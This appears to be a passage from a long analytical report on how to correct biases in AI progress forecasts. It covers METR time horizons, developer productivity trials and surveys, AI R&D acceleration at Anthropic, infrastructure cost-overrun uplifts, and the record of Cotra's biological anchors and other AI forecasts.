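The 80% figures are extrapolated from tasks on which the agents mostly failed, so they deserve little weight on their own, but they agree with Naam's finding of slow growth at 80%. Naam doesn't emphasise that the 50% horizon on real work doubled in about five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark. AI was completing much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

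These trends may also contain a selection effect. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that agents do well. The mix of tasks can greatly affect the overall rate, because agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write the software that serves models to users.

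Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, avoided this problem in one test by choosing the tasks itself. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A short real-work horizon doesn't mean that AI is of little use, however. In September, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026) described a system that could carry out well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time under human direction. A person who can direct, check and retry the work doesn't need 80% success on the first attempt. METR's other November study looked at results instead of tasks. Capability scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to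 2.8, and METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Still, horizons of minutes at 80% success are compatible with a large effect on research. Estimating one from the other requires knowing how much time people spend prompting, waiting and checking, which METR's productivity trials address more directly.

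### Which direction holds for which question

A forecaster estimating when AI will reach a given horizon on METR's own kind of task should move the date slightly later, because the published 50% figures for models near the top of the suite are probably too high. Even the full cut for Opus 4.6, from 12 hours to 5.6, is only 1.1 doublings, or less than five months at METR's estimate of 131 days per doubling since 2023. Counting failed human attempts would shorten that delay by six to eleven weeks. For models beyond the suite, such as Mythos Preview, the suite's ceiling may outweigh these errors, so the forecaster should widen the range without choosing a direction. The 80% horizon gives no good reason to shift the date either way.

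The benchmark horizon is too high as an estimate of how long a task an experienced employee can hand to an AI and expect back finished. All the evidence on real work supports this, and the error is much larger than any in METR's review. Naam's factor of 33 would delay a forecast date by about 22 months at the same pace of progress, or longer if the gap between the benchmark and real work keeps growing. The forecaster should move the date later, even though the size of the error could plausibly be a third of that or much larger.

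Timeline models built on horizons depend heavily on the growth rate, but the direction of any error in that rate is unclear. Noise inflates the newest models' horizons most, so removing it would slow the measured growth. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but couldn't test whether METR's stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would look too short, and true growth would be faster than measured. The choice of tasks had a larger effect than either analysis. When METR enlarged its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models' horizons came out shorter and newer models' horizons longer.

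## Experiments on how much AI speeds up programmers

Researchers can measure how much AI helps programmers by timing them on similar work with and without it. They usually express the result as uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a company's work. If a job takes 20% less time with AI, the uplift is 1/0.8, or 1.25x. METR has run two such trials with open-source developers. In the second, many developers withheld the tasks best suited to AI or declined to take part, so METR thinks the result understates the benefit by an unknown amount.

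### The 2025 slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug, from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they reported how long each task took. Because they listed the tasks before the coin flip, the measured benefit of AI couldn't be inflated if using it led them to write longer code or split one job into several.

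Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The measured slowdown is outdated because the models are long out of date, but the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is still useful. Work that would take an hour without AI took 1.19 hours with it, but the developers thought it had taken 0.8 hours, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

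### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new developers joined from a wider mix of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
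| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

METR (2026) calls the second result a likely lower bound on the benefit to these developers. More of the people it approached than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial missed those who expected AI to help most. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

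The direction of this selection effect depends on how developers' expectations relate to the real savings. Developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, but the first trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be. If the expectations were unrelated to the real savings, the withheld tasks would resemble the submitted ones, and leaving them out would cause no bias.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), used the forecasts that developers had made before each coin flip. AI cut task time by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This is some evidence that developers' expectations weakly predicted where AI would save more time. However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because higher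 thresholds gave a bigger difference, and didn't calculate how much of the difference could be chance.

The true saving could be less than 4% even if METR is right about the direction of the bias, because random error can outweigh it, as in the example of the 2030 arrival date. The interval for the new developers runs from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown. If the error is roughly normal on a log scale, there is about a one-in-four chance that AI saved them no time on the tasks they submitted.

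METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks made the selection worse. Developers who are paid less have less reason to put up with tedious work, which would hide more of AI's benefit. But lower pay may also have put off busy or well-paid developers for reasons unrelated to AI, and those developers might benefit from AI more or less than average. Comparing the two trials therefore mixes the effect of better AI with the effect of a different group of people.

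Several other problems have no clear direction. Developers who ran AI agents often did unrelated work while they waited. If they counted the waiting time, the trial understates the time saved, but if they forgot to count the time they spent checking on the agents, it overstates the time saved. Some said that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. Extra tests would be a benefit that the time measurements leave out, while sloppier code would offset part of the time saved. Some developers also abandoned tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on slow tasks, the average time without AI is too short, and the trial understates the time saved. METR judged all these problems less serious than the selection.

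### Bounding the effect of the missing tasks

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to draw conclusions from incomplete data without assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. Applied to the trial, it starts from an identity:

overall saving = (1 − m) × saving on submitted tasks + m × saving on missing tasks,

where m is the missing share of the work, measured by the hours it would take without AI. The trial estimates the saving on submitted tasks. The analyst then puts in the lowest and highest believable savings on the missing ones, and the two answers are Manski's bounds. More submitted tasks would make the first term more precise, but they wouldn't bring the bounds closer together than m times the range assumed for the missing tasks.

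Nobody knows how much work developers withheld or how much time AI would have saved on it. As an illustration, suppose they withheld a quarter of their work, and AI would have saved between 4% and 75% of the time on it. Combined with the 4% saving measured on the rest, the overall saving would be between 4% and about 22% (0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 75%), an uplift of 1.04x to 1.28x.

The lower end of that range comes entirely from assuming that AI helps at least as much on withheld tasks as on submitted ones. With no assumptions, the overall saving can't exceed 28%, because AI can't save more than all of the time on a task. But there is no lower bound, because a task could take any amount of time longer with AI. METR's lower bound therefore depends on what developers told it about why they withheld tasks. Their accounts are reasonable evidence, and TFD's comparison gives them some support, but the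 trial's timings alone can't establish the bound.

The same equation gives the share of work that would have to be missing for the overall uplift to be 2x, which means saving half the time. If AI saved 75% of the time on the missing work, that work would have to make up about 65% of the total. Even if AI did the missing work instantly, the share would have to be 48%.

METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which makes a 2x speedup look unlikely for the people it studied. But counting tasks can understate how much work is missing. A developer who submits ten two-hour tasks and withholds one 20-hour task has withheld half the work. METR didn't publish the number of missing hours, so the data don't rule out a 2x speedup, though it would require an unusual combination of circumstances.

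### Putting a distribution on the missing tasks

Epidemiologists can go beyond a range by using probabilistic bias analysis. Suppose researchers examine everyone who now works in a factory to learn whether its dust damages workers' lungs. Those who fell ill may already have left, so the researchers will find too little damage. To adjust for this, they choose a distribution for the share of sick workers who left, draw thousands of values from it and correct the result for each. This gives them a new estimate and a new range, which reflects both random error and their uncertainty about how many sick workers left.

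The same method can be applied to the developers' missing tasks. The table again assumes, for illustration, that a quarter of the work is missing and the measured saving is 4%. It shows only how the central estimate moves.

| Belief about the saving on missing tasks | Average saving on missing tasks | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 4% to 75%, equally likely | 40% | 13% |
| Most likely 4%, steadily less likely up to 75% | 28% | 10% |
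| Same as TFD's tasks with large expected savings | 12% | 6% |

All three answers lie within Manski's bounds, and the highest is about twice the lowest. The first two rows rely only on the assumed shape of a distribution. The third uses some data, but developers may have withheld tasks on which AI would have helped far more than on any they submitted.

TFD makes a rougher adjustment. It assumes that half of all tasks and developers are missing, that AI saves seven percentage points more time on missing tasks than on submitted ones, and that missing developers resemble the participant who gained most, with an estimated time saving of 25%. These assumptions, chosen to favour a large saving, give a time saving of about 20%, or an uplift of 1.25x. TFD stresses that no such calculation can recover data nobody collected, but 1.25x is a reasonable high estimate for ordinary open-source work in late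 2025.

### Why surveys probably err upward

AI companies can also survey their own programmers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a geometric mean uplift of 4x among staff using Claude Mythos Preview, based on a Slack poll of 130 people. Its surveys for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey cited in it provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own productivity.

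People may also be answering a different question from the one a forecaster wants answered. METR (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), with an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the same work takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33x. But the programmer still spends four hours a day on pull requests and now writes eight of them. Without AI, this new day's work would take 12 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5x.

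The increase in the value of the work is between the two figures. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the increase is 1.41x. The gap between the two figures widens as AI improves. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The lower figure is then 1.67x, the increase in value is 2.24x, and the higher figure is 3x.

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. A dashboard that would take a week by hand and an hour with AI counts as an enormous time saving, even if the project hardly needed it. Survey estimates of how long today's work would take without AI will therefore tend to exceed the gain in value, even if everyone answers accurately. A trial that used only pre-AI tasks would tend to understate the gain. METR's own trials probably fell between the two, because developers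 chose the tasks when they already had AI. This ordering assumes that people know where AI helps and divide their time accordingly. It can reverse if they use AI because it is fun, or to practise for the future.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to try to separate gains in value from gains in speed. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people reported gains in value of 10x or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed responded, so this survey has a selection problem too and may overrepresent enthusiasts.

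Estimates from records of actual use are also high. METR (2026) had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 sessions that seven of its staff ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x. METR calls these a soft upper bound, because the sessions cover only work that people chose to give to AI and the model usually estimated longer times than the staff did. In a sample of one person's work, tasks they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. Epoch AI applied the method to 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex software. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours unaided. This shows how much people can now produce, but as a measure of value it is biased upward in the same way.

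### Whether the two sources bracket the truth

A forecaster who has a trial that errs low and a survey that errs high might hope to place the true uplift between them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did roughly this in mid-2026 to estimate the uplift for programmers at AI companies, an input to a model that predicts when coding will be fully automated. He treated METR's 1.04x as "something like a lower bound", took account of Anthropic's 4x while noting that its staff were probably biased upwards, and settled on 2x. He also drew on AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole.

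The 2x estimate is almost exactly the geometric midpoint of 1.04x and 4x, which may be a coincidence. But the midpoint depends on the scale. The group's model extrapolates the uplift minus one, and on that scale the bounds are 0.04 and 3, with a geometric midpoint of 0.35, or an uplift of 1.35x. The plain average of 1.04x and 4x is about 2.5x. Because the bounds are so far apart, the estimate depends mostly on judgement, and 2x is only as reliable as the other evidence for it.

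There is also a question of whether the ends belong to the same bracket.

| | METR's second trial | Anthropic's April 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People | Open-source developers | Anthropic staff |
| AI | Publicly available tools, from August 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Work | Tasks listed in advance | Unclear |
| Evidence | Hours reported for each task | Staff's overall impressions |

Suppose the trial's estimate is too low for open-source developers and the survey's is too high for Anthropic's staff. The trial's estimate of 1.04x is then a lower bound for Anthropic only if its staff gain at least as much from AI as open-source developers do. They very probably do, since they had a much stronger model and more practice with it. But those advantages would make 1.04x a safe lower bound even if the trial had no selection effect. The bound is safe mainly because the two groups are so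 different, which is also why it is little help in estimating how far above 1.04x the true speedup at Anthropic is.

The ceiling comes from a survey of the right people, but its question was unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the survey, and distinguishes several meanings of "4x". It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, that it is as useful as having four times as many employees, or that last week's work would have taken four times as long without it. The first is a much larger effect than the second. If staff were thinking of their whole job, including meetings, the uplift on coding alone could be higher than they reported, in which case 4x isn't a ceiling for the number Kokotajlo wanted.

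The belief that people overestimate AI's speedup in surveys also has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. METR knows of only one study that compared self-reports with an experiment on the same people and the same measure, which is its own first trial of 16 developers. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5, their 4x would be about 2.7x. But many developers in the trial were new to Cursor, while Anthropic's staff use AI tools every day. The staff may judge the gain more accurately, or they may do more Cadillac tasks and overstate it by more.

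Estimates by people who tried to correct for all this fall inside the bracket, though they measure slightly different things. Redwood Research's article puts the uplift across all of Anthropic's work at about 1.55x, and at 1.75x for research engineering, with low confidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's statement that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI does nothing for the other half, a standard economic formula gives

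uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8x.

Kwa lowers this to about 2.5x, mainly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the estimate falls to between 1.8x and 2.1x. AI help with the other half of the job would raise it again, so the net direction of Kwa's error is unclear. These figures suggest that 2x is a sensible estimate for mid-2026, and they support it better than the two ends of the bracket do.

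### Estimates from late 2026

By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting an average uplift of about 12x with the company's best internal model, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these figures, which came from Slack polls, very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

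METR's November study of Anthropic's capability scores allows a check that relies on neither trials nor self-reports. METR attributed about 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 to AI, which means that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Redwood Research's article offers a rough formula for the link between labour and progress:

pace of progress = 1/3 + 2/3 × uplift^0.55,

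where the first third comes from using more computing power to train models. A pace of 1.7 then implies an uplift of almost 4x across all research work.

That number is very uncertain. METR's interval for the acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8, gives uplifts from 2.4x to 8x. Exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, which the article also calls somewhat plausible, give 2.8x and 11x. METR adds that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would mean the true uplift is lower. Still, the calculation suggests that by October the uplift had probably passed 2x, and that 12x was probably too high.

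It also suggests that some people had discounted the surveys too heavily. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The formula turns the spring estimate of 1.55x into a pace of 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range. Part of the difference from October is real growth, because the models improved a lot in between. The rest may be overcorrection, since people knew that staff exaggerate but not by how much.

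## AI forecasts that came out too slow, and correcting from past errors

Roads, railways and bridges usually cost more than their budgets, and the standard correction is to look up how far similar projects overran and add that percentage to the new estimate. This method, called reference class forecasting, doesn't require planners to know why the earlier budgets were too low. Most recent forecasts of AI progress have also erred in one direction, predicting slower progress than occurred, and a forecaster could try to correct new ones in the same way.

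### Percentages added to budgets

*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86% of the large transport projects in its data cost more than the budget that decision-makers had approved. The average overrun was 28%, and the bias stayed constant over the 86 years the data cover. The researchers could rule out random error with great confidence, because it would have made about as many budgets too high as too low. They blame optimism and deliberate underestimation, and quote a planner who admitted that planners often know a budget is too low, but that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Their critics Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui instead blame changes in scope and the complexity of the work. A planner can correct for past overruns without knowing which explanation is right, as long as whatever caused them is still operating.

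The UK finance ministry, HM Treasury, made the correction compulsory for large projects in 2003. Its guidance, *Optimism Bias*, gives default percentages for departments that lack their own records.

| Project type | Starting uplift on capital cost | Target by the time of contract |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
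| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and software development | 200% | 10% |

The Treasury confusingly calls the starting figures "upper bounds", but they are averages of past overruns, and some projects exceeded them. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through a non-standard civil engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million. The 66% uplift raises this to £166 million. The planners then identify a problem that would have added £30 million, and spend £10 million to prevent it. This raises the base cost to £110 million and reduces the uplift from £66 million to £36 million, for a total of £146 million. The uplift covers problems that nobody has dealt with yet, so keeping all of it after preventing one would count that problem twice.

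Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, checked whether the uplifts worked. An earlier review of 50 large British projects had found an average overrun of 38%. Among 39 transport projects approved after the rule took effect, the average was 5%, and 62% finished within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, where planners didn't use the method, 53% of 68 projects stayed within budgets meant to be sufficient 70% of the time.

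The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the effect. Park measured overruns from budgets that planners set after finishing the design, while the Treasury's historical averages come from an earlier stage, when estimates tend to be worse. The American projects overran by only 8% on average without any uplift. When Park recalculated the British budgets to meet the same 70% standard, the projects came in 5% under budget on average. By that comparison, the method reduced the average overrun by about 12 percentage points rather than 33. Individual projects were still hard to predict with the uplift, and results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

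Planners who expect an uplift may lower their first estimates, though Park's results suggest that this didn't cancel out the correction. A generous budget may also encourage people to spend it. Park's results can't rule this out, because a project that wastes its whole uplift still finishes within budget.

The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) concludes that the method beats others only when the past projects are similar to the new one, large enough and numerous enough. It suggests that 20 to 30 projects are sufficient. The right uplift also depends on its purpose. The median rail project overran by 19%, but a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget has to add 60%. For IT projects the median overrun was zero but the mean was 42%, so a ministry that pays for hundreds of them needs a large uplift even though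 a typical project needs none.

### Growth rates in the biological anchors report

In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published a draft report on when AI might become transformative, meaning it would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computing power it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. Nobody could measure the computing power needed, so she used the human brain as a guide, which is why her approach is called "biological anchors".

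According to a summary by Epoch AI, the lowest of Cotra's six estimates was about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, based on the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The highest was about 10⁴¹, based on all the computation in nervous systems since they evolved. She gave 65% of the weight to three estimates for an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain. These ranged from 10³² to 10³⁷, depending on how long it takes to find out whether the AI did well. GPT-3, the largest AI model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. She put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at about 8%, and her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

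Nobody can check that date yet, but most of the inputs behind it can now be checked. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares them with data from 2020 to 2025, drawing on an analysis by John Crox. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | Doubles every 2 years after 2025 | Close to expectations up to 2025 |
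| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | Close to expectations |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Also increased |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Grows 1.3 times a year | Grew 3.0 times a year |
| Effective compute | Grows 3.6 times a year at first | Grew 10.7 times a year |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error in effective compute, measured on a log scale, and the remaining inputs for the rest.

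A simplified calculation shows how much such errors matter. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 fell 12 orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion) short of the compute needed for transformative AI, which is roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's range. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years. Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025, and her long-run annual growth factors for spending (1.41), compute per dollar (1.32) and algorithms (1.3) multiply to give a g of about 2.4. The calculation leaves out the limits she set on the total growth of each.

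| Assumption | Growth per year to 2025 | Growth per year after 2025 | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6x | 2.4x | 2049 |
| One long-run rate 10% higher | 3.6x | 2.7x | 2047 |
| All three long-run rates 10% higher | 3.6x | 3.2x | 2043 |
| Algorithms at 3.0x, the rest as Cotra assumed | 8.3x | 5.6x | 2035 |
| Actual growth to 2025, then Cotra's rates | 10.7x | 2.4x | 2043 |
| Actual growth throughout | 10.7x | 10.7x | 2032 |

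A 10% error in one growth rate moves the date by about two years, and the same error in all three moves it by six. If some rates had been too high and others too low, the errors would have partly cancelled. Replacing all of Cotra's rates with the observed ones moves the date by 17 years, but 11 of those years depend on growth staying as fast after 2025 as it was before. Crox got a similar answer, 2030, by putting the observed figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model. That result is still a forecast, so it doesn't confirm that the rest of the model was right.

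Cotra's mistake about algorithms began with a judgement about which way her evidence was biased. In her main source, the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.68 times a year. She thought this probably overstated progress towards transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, so she assumed slower growth. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other and that some readers would adjust it the other way. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. In the simplified calculation, using the measured rate unchanged gives 2042, so her correction made the forecast about seven years worse.

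Cotra's report gave a wide range for the computing power required, but Astral Codex Ten points out that keeping only the middle estimates barely changes the result, because the high and low ones cancel out. The report allowed much too little uncertainty in the growth rates, which it entered into the model as single values. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this two years later and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

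Cotra thought the model gave too high a chance of very early dates, because it ignored bottlenecks such as regulation, and too low a chance by late dates, because researchers might find other routes to transformative AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thought the possibility of other routes made a median around 2050 too late. If existing methods were going to take that long, he argued, researchers would probably find better ones first. He looks right so far about the direction of the error, but existing methods have improved faster than expected and the replacement he had in mind hasn't appeared.

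### The record of other AI forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. On three AI benchmarks and the question of when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, which came in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

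The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A planner who chose "emerging technologies" as the reference class for AI would therefore not have found a consistent error to correct.

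By the end of 2024, forecasts of benchmark scores had improved a lot. A survey asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI scored the answers.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
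| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, only partly because forecasters underestimated growth. The survey gave them a months-old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. If they had applied the same growth to the right starting figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from expecting revenue to grow 3.4-fold when it grew nearly fivefold. Only 58% of the 80% ranges for revenue contained the result, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks.

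Forecasting errors in 2026 were again mostly too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares his own forecasts with those of several groups. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster than most people expected. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The largest miss was on open problems in mathematics. In December 2024 the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve one of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important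 open problems.

Some forecasts were about right or too fast. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. His prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress whose dates have since been revised. Leaders of AI companies were also somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that treating their predictions for the next six months as predictions for the next six to 18 would have worked well. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance that Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 comes true at around 6%. If that estimate is right, Anthropic's prediction needs a larger correction than the one Todd suggests.

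### Why a fixed percentage doesn't carry over

Speeding up every new AI forecast by the average past error can make some of them worse, as a small test on the 2025 survey shows. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts were on average 6.6 points too low. Adding 6.6 points to each would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld and worsened those for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. The average miss would have fallen only from 10.1 points to 9.8, even though the correction was calculated from the same four results.

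A forecaster's errors can also change direction from one year to the next. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra scored her predictions for 2025 and found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. If she had corrected her next benchmark forecasts for that error, she would have lowered them. But in March 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January already looked much too conservative.

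Forecasters also adjust without being told to. At the end of 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low before this news and about 10% too high after it. Similarly, a forecaster who uses the observed growth of 10.7 times a year has already corrected Cotra's threefold error. Applying that correction again would wrongly imply growth of about 32 times a year and move the date in the simplified calculation from 2032 to 2030.

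The number of independent errors is small as well. AI models that reason at length before answering, which arrived in late 2024, raised scores in mathematics, coding and computer use together, so anyone who underestimated them was wrong on many questions at once. If the errors of n forecasts have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are as informative about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

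independent forecasts. With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. A planner with 20 to 30 separate railways has much better evidence, and those railways also come from many countries and decades.

Predictions of when something will happen have a further selection effect. Suppose an unbiased forecaster predicts many events for 2030, and the errors have a standard deviation of four years. By 2026 about 16% of the events will have happened, all earlier than predicted. The late ones will still be pending, so in 2026 the forecaster will appear to have been too slow every time. The researchers' date of 2054 for a famous mathematics problem is open to this objection, because an error in the other direction couldn't have shown up for decades. The objection doesn't apply to questions with a fixed date, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue at the end of 2025.

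Benchmarks and revenue may also be the wrong guide to the outcomes people care about most. Forecasters underestimated both, but they got GDP and employment about right and overestimated public concern. Raising those three forecasts to correct for the error on benchmarks would have made them worse.

### What remains of the case for a shift

These objections weaken the case for a fixed percentage, but they don't explain the whole pattern. Forecasts with fixed dates were too slow in both the 2022 tournament and 2026, though different people made many of them. Revenue exceeded expectations in both 2025 and 2026, and it depends on what customers will pay rather than on test design.

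These errors also have a plausible cause that could persist, as optimism does among planners. Several of the forecasters had a measured growth rate but assumed slower growth. Cotra did this with algorithmic progress. Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the older, slower one, because he couldn't tell which would continue. Many people in the 2025 survey assumed that revenue would grow two or three times in a year, which would have been too little even from the right starting point. Todd says his forecasts improved once he stopped choosing the midpoint and paid more attention to how benchmark scores rise, since going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

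This suggests correcting the method instead of the result, by starting from the current trend and slowing it down only for a specific reason. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters on average failed to beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that this was partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Extrapolation also doesn't prevent errors when a trend speeds up or is poorly measured. Using the AlexNet rate unchanged would have removed just under a third of Cotra's error about algorithms.

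A forecaster who finds that a prediction rests on an older, slower trend should therefore move it towards faster progress by the difference between that trend and the current one. If the prediction already uses the current trend, past errors give little reason to move its centre, but they do justify a wider range. For revenue, even people who expected rapid progress gave ranges that were too narrow, so more of the extra width should go on the high side.

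## The AI Futures Project's adjustments for what its model leaves out

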